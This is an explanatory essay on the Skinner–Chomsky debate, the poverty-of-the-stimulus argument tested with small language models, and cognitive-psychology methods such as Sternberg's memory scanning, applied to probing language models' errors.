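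MacCorquodale complained, with some justification, that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of doctrines, many of which belonged to other behaviorists. Chomsky's review spent several paragraphs on evidence that animals learn without satisfying a bodily need, including Blodgett's work with rats and experiments in which monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. This is evidence against the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger, but Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky mentioned. Skinner could simply count the view as a reinforcer. In a 1967 preface, Chomsky explained that he had intended a general critique of behaviorist ideas about the mind and had chosen Skinner's book as the most careful presentation of them.

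MacCorquodale also said that Chomsky had treated a hypothesis as if it were a failed proof. He agreed that nobody had tested Skinner's account of speech, but argued that this did not make it wrong. He thought scientists should assume that principles from the laboratory hold elsewhere until they find otherwise. He added that Chomsky never mentioned multiple causes, which Skinner discussed throughout the book. He also said that we often predict complex behavior without knowing what goes on inside a person.

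Chomsky answered MacCorquodale in a 1973 footnote. He said he had argued that Skinner's statements were either plainly false or empty, and had not been trying to disprove Skinner with data. He added that MacCorquodale had defended the statements by choosing the empty readings.

Palmer, who calls himself a partisan of Skinner, replies that Skinner meant his terms literally. Chomsky had written that when Skinner called a hobby "reinforcing", he could not mean that it makes the behavior leading to it more probable, and must mean that we enjoy it. Skinner answered that he meant precisely that the behavior becomes more probable, not that we enjoy the hobby. Palmer's own example is a joke that gets a big laugh. The teller should then be more likely to tell it to people who haven't heard it, though reinforcement may seem to have failed because the teller won't repeat it to the same people.

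Palmer's example shows that "reinforcement" can have some content outside the laboratory. We could ask people to tell two jokes, arrange for an audience to laugh at only one of them, and predict that they will tell that one to the next audience. The prediction could turn out wrong, and we can make it without knowing what the teller wants. Chomsky was therefore too quick to treat every such use of the word as a paraphrase of "liking". Some of his mockery also misrepresents Skinner. He joked that if confirming a theory means strengthening a verbal response, scientists could do it by forcing crowds at gunpoint to shout the theory. Palmer points out that Skinner had made confirmation depend on the kind of evidence and the reliability of the speakers.

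Chomsky's charge that Skinner's explanations are empty still holds for much of the book. MacCorquodale was right that an untested hypothesis may be true, but a hypothesis must rule something out, and "a subtle property of the painting" rules out nothing. Appealing to multiple causes makes this worse if the analyst can add another cause whenever a remark doesn't fit. Chomsky's argument from new sentences also survives the replies. We can predict what people will say without looking inside them when the situation resembles earlier ones, but for a new sentence we need to know which resemblances matter to the speaker. That depends on what the speaker has learned, which we can't determine from a list of past reinforcements.

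Neither argument rules out a role for reinforcement in learning to speak. Chomsky called it an important factor, along with observation, curiosity and imitation. Therapists also use Skinner's categories to teach language to children with autism, although Palmer accepts that this success does not bear directly on Chomsky's objections.

### "It was in the training data"

Suppose a language model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Someone explains that people often make this mistake online, so it was in the training data. But the right answer, Canberra, was in the training data too, so the same person could have explained that answer in the same way. Explanations based on rewards have the same problem. If a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, we can say that raters rewarded it for being agreeable, and if it corrects the user, that they rewarded it for being accurate. As with the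 painting, we choose the cause after hearing the remark.

Skinner could not have repaired his explanations by checking records, because nobody had recorded everything his speakers had heard or every response they had received. Developers of a language model can keep the training text and the scores they gave to the model's answers, though many companies don't share these records with outside researchers. Anyone who has them can predict which documents or rewards should matter, and then test the prediction.

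One way to do this is training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular documents contributed to an output. In principle, the influence of a document on an answer is a simple difference:

influence = log-probability of the answer after training with the document − log-probability after training without it

If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 with a certain web page in its training data and 0.15 without it, the page doubled the probability of the mistake. Retraining a large model once for every document would cost far too much, so researchers usually estimate the difference. In a simple version, they compare the change in the weights that would make the document more probable with the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. These estimates are approximate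 and can mislead when thousands of pages repeat the same claim, because removing any one page may make almost no difference.

Controlled retraining is a more direct test. Researchers train another copy of the model with a whole group of documents removed, or with different rewards, and keep everything else the same. For example, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. In games with that opening, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it was not merely repeating games from its training data.

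The codebook experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows the opposite case. Their networks could recite the entries in their codebooks but could almost never use some of them to encode a message from memory. "It was in the training data" was true of every entry, so it could not explain the difference. The explanation that worked was more specific, namely that the networks could use an entry from memory if their training had included messages that used it. The researchers had chosen those entries before training began.

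## Do language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument?

According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which grew out of Chomsky's review of Skinner, the speech children hear does not contain enough information to determine the grammar they acquire, so they must have innate constraints on what they learn. Some researchers think language models refute this argument because the models start training with no rules of grammar and end up writing fluent English.

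### The argument and its classic case

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, found that writers had mixed 13 different claims together under this name. They picked out the version they thought strongest, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Children learn their first language either with the help of innate knowledge about language or by data-driven learning, which means generalizing from experience by the methods they also use to learn other things.
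2. A data-driven learner can't learn anything for which it lacks crucial evidence.
3. Children learn things about their language for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. Therefore children are not data-driven learners (from 2 and 3).
5. Therefore children have innate knowledge about language (from 1 and 4).

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, none of which concerns rewards, stimuli or habits. A data-driven learner could be a child who learns by reinforcement, as Skinner proposed, but also a child who forms and tests hypotheses, or a neural network. The argument therefore applies to any learner without innate linguistic constraints, and refuting it would not show that Skinner's account of speech was right.

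The classic case is the yes/no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front: "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could arrive at either of two rules:

- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (a word like "is", "can" or "will").
- Structural rule: move the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

Both rules give the right question for every simple sentence. They give different questions when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The dog that is in the corner is hungry." The linear rule moves the first "is" and produces "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" The structural rule moves the second and produces "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?"

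In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged three to five with requests such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The younger children often got the question wrong, but according to *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002), none of them made the mistake the linear rule predicts. If they had heard only simple questions, nothing in their experience favored the structural rule. Legate and Yang add that many other rules would also fit simple questions, such as moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number.

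### How rare are the crucial sentences?

Chomsky claimed that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without hearing a sentence that distinguishes the two rules. Pullum and Scholz objected that nobody had checked. When they searched a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the fifteenth question was such a sentence. Another was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", which the linear rule would turn into "Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" Newspaper text differs from what children hear, but recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina also contained such questions. In "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", the adult moved the main "is" and left "was" in place.

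Legate and Yang replied that the Nina examples came from the recording session that had the most of them. Across all 56 sessions, adults spoke 46,499 sentences, of which 14 were questions like the one about the dolly. None was a yes/no question with a relative clause in its subject, and the recordings of a second child, Adam, contained none either.

To judge whether 14 questions were enough, they compared them with the evidence for something else English-speaking children learn at about three, which is to stop leaving out subjects. One clue that English requires subjects is the meaningless "there" in sentences like "There's a dog outside." Such sentences made up about 1.2% of what adults said to children. The 14 questions made up 0.03% of what adults said to Nina, about one fortieth as much.

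This comparison assumes that different learning problems need evidence at about the same rate, which may be false. Even at Nina's low rate, a child who hears two million sentences will hear about 600 of the crucial ones.

Both sides were counting direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction the child has to learn, and Pullum and Scholz did not dispute that the child needs it. But children also get indirect evidence from related constructions. A child who hears both "The dog barked" and "The dog that is in the corner barked" could conclude that "the dog that is in the corner" can go wherever "the dog" goes. After hearing "Is the dog hungry?", the child could then form "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" without ever having heard a question like it. In that case the missing sentences are not crucial, and the third premise fails for this example however rare they are.

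A nativist can answer that only a child who already expects sentences to consist of phrases would draw this conclusion. To find out whether that expectation has to be innate, we need to test a learner that doesn't start with it.

### A child's share of words

The leading language models are poor test cases because they have had plenty of direct evidence. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 to 60 million. At 50 million words per child, a model trained on a trillion words has received as much language as 20,000 children. Even if only one sentence in several thousand distinguishes the linear rule from the structural one, the training data would contain millions of such sentences. A model could therefore learn to form questions correctly even if a child's experience is too poor to teach them.

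Training a network on about as many words as a child hears is a much better test. Researchers have done this since 2023 in the annual BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. If a network with no built-in grammar learns what children learn from this much text, children could in principle learn it without built-in grammar too. Failure would be weaker evidence, because another kind of network might succeed. Children also get answers when they speak and see what people are talking about, although blind children learn language without seeing it.

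The rule a network learns depends on its training task as well as its data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on yes/no questions that used the same training data. In the earlier one, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the linear rule, while in the later one, networks with a more realistic training task learned the structural rule. Networks can therefore learn either rule from the same sentences, even without a built-in preference for one. But most successes with questions have come from artificial sentences, which are much tidier than what people say to children.

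### Four phenomena without direct evidence

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, brought these tests together in a benchmark called PoSH-Bench. It covers four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar:

- Yes/no questions. "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is grammatical, but "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
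- Islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't reach into. We can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which concerns what words like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- "Wanna". We can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", even though "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine.

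The researchers trained networks from scratch on 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In the three smaller collections, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including speech to children, and the rest was simple writing such as short stories. They also made a version of each of these three collections without any direct evidence for the four phenomena. They tested each network on 4,500 pairs of sentences like those above. A pair counted as correct if the grammatical sentence was more predictable to the network, so guessing would score 50%.

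The table gives results for transformers and for a much simpler program that predicts each word from only the four before it.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50 million words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 100 million words, with direct evidence | Four-word program, 50 million words, no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
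| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 61% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 75% |

Transformers trained on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence of the four phenomena, scored above chance on all of them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that the input is too poor to support any generalization without innate constraints.

The results for the simple program suggest more caution. It can't keep track of a relative clause longer than a few words, yet it did slightly better than the transformers on yes/no questions and nearly as well on "wanna". Scores in this range can evidently come from learning which words tend to occur next to each other. The transformers also got no better at yes/no questions when trained on more text, and with 100 million words their score was no longer distinguishable from chance. Yes/no questions are the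 most famous example in the debate, and the transformers' results on them give the least reason to doubt Chomsky.

Binding is better evidence against him. The simple program did worse than chance, while the transformers reached 65% without having seen a sentence that directly showed which person "herself" refers to. Restoring the direct evidence did not raise the score, which was then 62% with 50 million words. The networks therefore learned what they did learn about binding mostly from other sentences.

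But the transformers learned binding slowly. In earlier experiments, children's accuracy on binding rose from about 58% at age four to 89% at six. The transformers were still at 73% after 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by age six. On complex yes/no questions, the older children in Crain and Nakayama's study were right 80% of the time. The children had to speak or act out sentences, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap on questions is too large for the difference in tasks to fully explain.

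Yang and colleagues tested whether three kinds of head start would help networks learn grammar. They trained some networks on strings of nested brackets before any English. In others, a grammatical analysis of each sentence directed attention toward related words. A third group started with a strong bias toward recent words, which faded during training, to imitate a young child's limited memory. With 10 million words of training text, the grammatical analysis and the bias toward recent words improved scores on broad tests of grammar, but the effects on PoSH-Bench were smaller and inconsistent. The grammatical analysis helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while the brackets and the fading bias together helped with islands. Each idea could have been implemented differently, so these results don't rule any of them out.

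A separate experiment makes a stronger case for indirect evidence. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) broke up every noun phrase in their training text that had more than one such modifier, so their networks saw "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never the two modifiers together. The networks still preferred the usual order in 70% to 76% of test sentences. People who learn an invented language from similarly incomplete examples also prefer orders of this kind. But the networks' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people's is usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The networks also trained on the same 100 million tokens up to 40 times, while a child hears most sentences once.

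### Impossible languages

Chomsky has another objection to drawing conclusions about people from language models. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he wrote that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language, in his sense, is one that humans could not acquire in the normal way, for example because its rules depend on counting words. If a network learns such a language as easily as English, it lacks whatever restricts human learners.

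Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. One version put the words of each sentence in random order, another reversed them, and a third placed the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. The researchers measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

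English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and random order had the highest. The networks also learned to predict the singular or plural marker sooner and more strongly when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues think this is because words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages, and training a network to predict the next token favors such languages. This preference is not specific to grammar, and nobody designed it.

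Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, were not persuaded. Random word order is hard because there is no pattern to learn. Another of the hardest languages scrambled sentences in a fixed way that depended on their length, so the network had to learn a different word order for each sentence length, which any learner would find harder than English. In their view, the important cases are the impossible languages that networks learned almost as easily as English, because a good model of a human learner should fail on those. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered language in the study was harder than English. That is correct, but the difference was small for reversed sentences, and Kallini and colleagues themselves call it "quite minimal" for the counting rule.

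Two later studies tested whether the result holds outside English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that nearly every one was easier for the model than its own scrambled versions. The exception was Italian, which was about as hard as a version with every two tokens swapped. But as a group, the real languages were not easier than the impossible ones. For example, English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

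Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a more negative result with nine languages and six kinds of alteration. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Local shuffling made eight of the nine languages harder, but reversing whole sentences did so for only two. Real languages also differed more from one another than from their own impossible versions.

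Ziv and colleagues used different training text, settings and ways of dividing text into tokens, any of which might explain the disagreement. They argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on such details. Kallini and colleagues found a preference for languages that keep related words together, and this has held up fairly well in these studies. There is much less evidence of a preference against languages that reverse sentences or have rules based on counting words. These languages matter most to Chomsky's argument because they are orderly and learnable in principle.

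It is also unclear whether people would pass this test. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned some real rules of Italian and some impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the adults learned both kinds about equally well and fast. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which showed that people used different brain regions for the two kinds of rule. So learning speed may be the wrong thing to compare, and it may be better to look for a similar difference inside the networks. Kallini and colleagues looked for one by swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that networks handled the counting rule and the English-like rule in much the same way.

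These experiments don't test whether a child needs innate grammar to learn English. If a network learned English from 50 million words, and learned reversed English just as quickly, it would still have learned English without innate grammar, though it would do little to explain why no human language works in reverse.

### Do models replace theories of grammar?

In a 2023 paper titled "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued, according to Yang and colleagues, that language models can themselves serve as comprehensive theories of language. Chomsky disagrees because he thinks a theory of human language should explain why people can learn some languages and not others, and a program that can learn anything doesn't explain this.

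Roni Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla made a more specific case against the models by testing them on exceptions to the island rules. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical, but "Who did he trust after seeing?" is acceptable if he trusted the same person he saw. The models did not capture exceptions of this kind. If a learner without linguistic constraints fails even with far more text than a child hears, and children succeed, then children probably have something the learner lacks. On this view, language models support the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. But the inference depends on the models tested, and newer ones may do better. Katzir and Danny Fox also object that a language model doesn't separate how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical, whereas people can recognize a very improbable sentence as grammatical.

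Futrell and Mahowald reject both extremes. They say that language models do not replace linguistic theories and are not evidence against innate biases. What they dispute is that the biases must be specific to language and absolute. Suppose a child starts out thinking that structural rules are 100 times as likely as linear ones. The odds then change with experience:

new odds = starting odds × (probability of what the child hears under the structural rule ÷ its probability under the linear rule)

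Simple questions fit both rules equally well, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1. The child therefore uses the structural rule without having heard a crucial sentence. But if everyone around the child followed the linear rule, the child would switch to it after enough examples, which an absolute ban on linear rules would prevent. Such a preference could be innate, and it could be specific to language or part of a general preference for some kinds of pattern. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest looking for preferences like this by changing a network's design, for example by limiting its memory, and testing whether impossible languages then become harder for it to learn.

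### Is innate grammar necessary, and do people have it?

The claim that innate grammar is logically required is the more vulnerable one. Its defenders argued that because certain sentences are rare, no learner without linguistic constraints could acquire the rules those sentences illustrate. The results on binding and word order show that this inference is unsafe, because networks learned part of the pattern even after researchers had removed the sentences. A linguist who wants to show that innate grammar is necessary now has to show that the indirect evidence is inadequate too. However, no network in these experiments matched a six-year-old's abilities when given a six-year-old's experience, and the networks made very little progress on yes/no questions. Some constraint specific to language may therefore still be necessary, though nobody has proved that it is.

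None of this supports the claim that humans have no innate grammar. Even a network that learned everything a child learns, from the same number of words, would show only that such learning is possible without innate grammar. Children might still learn in another way. They may learn faster than networks because they are born with some knowledge of grammar, because they are better general learners, or because seeing and talking to people helps more than text does. To decide between these explanations, researchers will need evidence about children as well as networks.

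## How did psychologists infer mental processes they could not see?

Chomsky explained speech by a grammar that nobody can observe. In the same years, psychologists began to propose hidden processes behind memory, attention and problem solving. Behaviorists reasonably worried that a vague inner process could explain anything. The new approach, information-processing theory, treated a person as a system that takes in information, stores it, transforms it and acts on it. Communication engineers and programmers already had exact terms for such systems. Psychologists could use those terms to predict what behavior a hidden process should produce, then check whether people behaved that way.

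### Channels, filters and programs

Engineers measure information in bits. A choice among eight equally likely possibilities carries 3 bits, because three yes/no questions settle it. George Miller applied this measure to people in a 1956 paper, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". In one experiment he reviewed, listeners heard tones of different pitch and identified each by number. They hardly ever confused two or three tones, but made many mistakes with more than about five. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, as if the listeners could identify six tones perfectly and no more. Miller compared the listener to a communication channel with a fixed capacity.

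Immediate memory has a limit too, but Miller found that the number of bits it can hold depends on the material. People can repeat back about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits in total, but also about five short words, which carry about 50 bits if they come from a list of a thousand. He proposed that memory holds a limited number of "chunks", or familiar units. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to recode groups of binary digits as ordinary numbers, so that 101 became 5, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. A list of stimuli and responses would show that Smith had improved, but not that he did so by changing how he represented the digits.

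Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, used the same ideas to explain attention. He played three pairs of digits through headphones, sending one digit of each pair to each ear at the same time. Listeners usually reported all three digits from one ear, then the three from the other. In his 1958 book *Perception and Communication*, Broadbent proposed that a filter selects one stream of sound by a physical feature, such as the ear it arrives at, and passes only that stream to a system of limited capacity. If so, listeners should learn nothing about the meaning of the other stream. But in 1959 Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in the ear they were ignoring. Anne Treisman then suggested that the filter weakens the other stream without blocking it. Broadbent's first version was wrong, but unlike Skinner's "subtle properties" of a painting, it was precise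 enough for an experiment to disprove.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and offered a working computer program as a theory. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which in 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. The program worked backward from each theorem, looking for simpler statements from which it would follow. Trying every possible proof would eventually have produced the same results, but far too slowly to be useful. A program has to specify every step, so its authors can't leave the hard part to an unexplained inner process. If it runs and finds proofs, those steps are sufficient for finding proofs. People may not take the same steps, so Newell and Simon later compared a program's steps with what people said while thinking aloud.

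### Searching a list of digits

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, inferred a hidden process from differences of a few hundredths of a second. Participants saw a list of one to six digits, one digit at a time. About two seconds later they saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time, so their mistakes revealed little. Their response times, however, rose in an almost perfectly straight line:

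response time ≈ 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits in memory

Responses took about 473 milliseconds when people had two digits to remember and about 625 when they had six. Sternberg proposed that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, at 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

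If such a search stopped when it found a match, a "no" answer with six digits in memory would need all six comparisons, but a "yes" answer would need only 3.5 on average, because the match is equally likely to be in any position. For a list of *s* digits, the average for "yes" would be (*s* + 1)/2. Each extra digit would therefore add 38 milliseconds to a "no" and only 19 to a "yes".

The two slopes were almost the same. For lists of two to six digits, they differed by about 3 milliseconds per digit, which is within the margin of error. One-digit lists were an exception because "yes" answers to them were unusually fast, but this makes the "yes" line steeper, whereas stopping early would make it shallower. In a second experiment, where participants kept the same list for many trials, the overall slope was again 38 milliseconds per digit, and the two slopes differed by less than 2 milliseconds.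 Sternberg concluded that the search runs to the end of the list even after it has found a match.

Sternberg pointed out that comparing every digit before checking for a match, though it looks wasteful, could save time if checking is slow and interrupts the search. Suppose a check takes 100 milliseconds. Comparing all six digits and then checking once takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison takes 138 milliseconds per digit. When the answer is "yes", the match comes after 3.5 digits on average, so the search takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 milliseconds.

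The participants did not know they were doing any of this. They said they silently repeated the digits. But the search covered 25 to 30 digits per second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently, so it was probably not the process they reported.

### One at a time or all at once?

The person might also compare all the digits at the same time. Sternberg ruled out two versions of this idea. If all the comparisons started and finished together in a fixed time, longer lists would take no longer. If the comparison times varied independently and the person waited for the slowest, each extra digit would add less time than the one before. The highest number in a throw of dice increases in the same way, averaging 3.5 with one die, about 4.5 with two, and only about 5.6 with six. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that such a process could produce and found that the real increase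 was bigger.

Parallel comparisons could still explain the results if they slowed one another down, as Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Suppose that all the comparisons share a fixed amount of mental capacity, and that a single comparison with all of that capacity takes 38 milliseconds. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and takes four times as long, so all four finish together after 152 milliseconds. A search that checks all four digits one at a time also takes 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds. In both cases, "yes" and "no" answers take equally long. This version unrealistically assumes that comparison times never vary, but by the early 1970s Townsend and others had found more natural parallel models that produce the same straight lines.

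According to Townsend, a rising line shows mainly that capacity is limited, and a flat line can be much stronger evidence for parallel processing. He complained that many psychologists kept treating a rising line as proof of a serial search. Sternberg still defended the serial account half a century later.

Psychologists do have better tests. In one, experimenters look for two changes that each slow a different process. The table shows what should happen if each process normally takes 100 milliseconds, each change adds 50, and the person can't answer until both processes have finished.

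| | Neither slowed | First slowed | Second slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| At the same time | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms |

The delays add up only if the processes run one after the other. The test also requires each change to affect just one process, which researchers have to establish separately. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still calls serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart".

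### Converging operations and their limit

Any single test rests on assumptions like these, so psychologists combine several. In 1956, Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen named this strategy "converging operations", meaning a set of experiments that together eliminate the rival explanations of a result. They used different measurements to test one idea about a hidden process, whereas Bridgman's operationalism treated each kind of measurement as defining a separate concept.

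Sternberg used the strategy too. He gave people extra material to remember that had nothing to do with the answer, and the line did not change, so he could reject the idea that they answered more slowly after longer lists just because remembering more digits is tiring. The number of possible "no" digits made no difference either, so he could also reject the idea that people were confusing more digits with one another.

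Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found another straight-line relationship in 1971. They showed people two drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the objects were the same shape or mirror images. When the shapes matched, the time people took to answer rose steadily with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four at 180. The natural explanation is that people rotate a mental image of one object, at about 60 degrees per second, until it lines up with the other.

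Some psychologists doubted that the mind contains anything like a picture, and thought it might store the object as a description. In 1978 John Anderson argued that behavior could not settle the dispute. Take any theory that combines a representation with a process, and translate the representation into a different one without losing any distinctions. A new process can then produce the same behavior:

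new process = translate back → run the old process → translate again

For example, a program that stored the cubes as a list of coordinates and recalculated them one degree at a time would also take longer for larger angles, without using a picture. Anderson thought that, without decisive evidence from the brain, nobody could establish whether the representation was a picture or a description.

His argument shows that a mimic is always possible, but the mimic may still be a poor explanation. A program with a list of coordinates could calculate the final position in a single step. We have to make it turn the object one degree at a time to match the data, while someone who proposes a turning image expects gradual rotation from the start. We can reasonably prefer the theory that predicted the result, although it could still be false.

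### What a model's mistakes reveal

Model researchers who see only outputs are in much the same position as Sternberg. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that because models first learn to predict internet text, probability should affect their answers even on tasks where it ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer to a coded message is the one that maximizes

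P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well a sentence fits the code, and the second is how common that sentence is. A perfect decoder would need only the first, because only one sentence would fit. But if a model is unsure of some letters, the right sentence might fit only ten times better than a wrong one that is a hundred times more common. The model should then prefer the wrong sentence by ten to one.

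To test this, the researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make a third set. They encoded every sentence by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the least probable ones. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

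When the shift was 12 places, which is much rarer online, GPT-4 decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Moving every letter by the wrong amount would have produced gibberish, so GPT-4 was evidently doing something else. It also spelled 99.9% of a thousand test words correctly, so it is unlikely to have failed from not knowing which letters the words contained.

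In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models and found similar effects. These results count against the theory that the models simply follow the letter-shifting rule. They don't show what the models do instead, and the researchers say explicitly that they are not claiming a model calculates the two factors above.

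*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measures such preferences directly. The researchers gave small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. All the shifts were equally likely, but every model favored some, and different models favored different ones. The paper describes the inferred preferences as a summary of behavior, not as something stored in the model, which makes them an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms.

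### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better than older models, especially on rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

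Models have improved greatly since o1, so these percentages are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. But the researchers predicted only which problems would be harder for a model, and that prediction can remain true as accuracy rises. The prediction becomes difficult to test with accuracy alone once a model gets nearly everything right.

Counting is still hard enough to make language models fail. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Wherever they could measure a limit, the model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, a pattern similar to GPT-4's success with 30 letters and failure with 29. Other answers were wrong by a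 round amount, often exactly 100.

Dai and Fan then used something close to converging operations. A model might drop a hundred only when it writes out a multi-digit number, so they asked for the answer in words or with spaces between the digits. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numbers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. The error therefore arose before the model wrote its final answer, though perhaps while it was writing out its reasoning.

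They also changed what the models counted. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. A general-purpose counter should work equally well with either separator. Finally, they gave two models a second task while they counted, a method psychologists use to test whether two activities draw on the same limited capacity. Most of the second tasks lowered the limit no more than extra text of the same length did, so there is little evidence so far that counting shares its capacity with other tasks.

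### What can replace response time?

Psychologists' methods for analyzing mistakes and choices carry over to models quite easily. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments on 35 models. In one, the player pumps up an imaginary balloon, earns more with each pump, and loses everything if it bursts. Two versions of Llama 2 got the same score, but their choices put them at opposite extremes of risk-taking. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times without it getting tired or remembering earlier trials.

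Response time is much less useful for studying language models. A standard language model puts every token through the same layers, however hard the question is. It can also compare a test digit with every digit in the prompt at once. The delay before an answer depends mostly on the length of the text, the hardware and how busy the hardware is. If researchers repeated Sternberg's experiment on such a model and response time stayed flat as the list of digits grew, they would mainly learn how the network was built.

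Psychologists can sometimes measure accuracy instead of response time. People find a green dot among red dots equally fast no matter how many red dots there are, but they take longer to find a green L among green Ts and red Ls as the number of letters grows. If they have to answer quickly, they make more mistakes as letters are added. Ananthaswamy, in *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar result in four models that can process images, including GPT-4o. Extra items did not lower the models' accuracy when color alone identified the target, but lowered it rapidly when the models had to combine color and shape. The researchers suggest that the models, like hurried people, confuse which features belong to which object. The accuracy scores support this explanation but can't confirm it.

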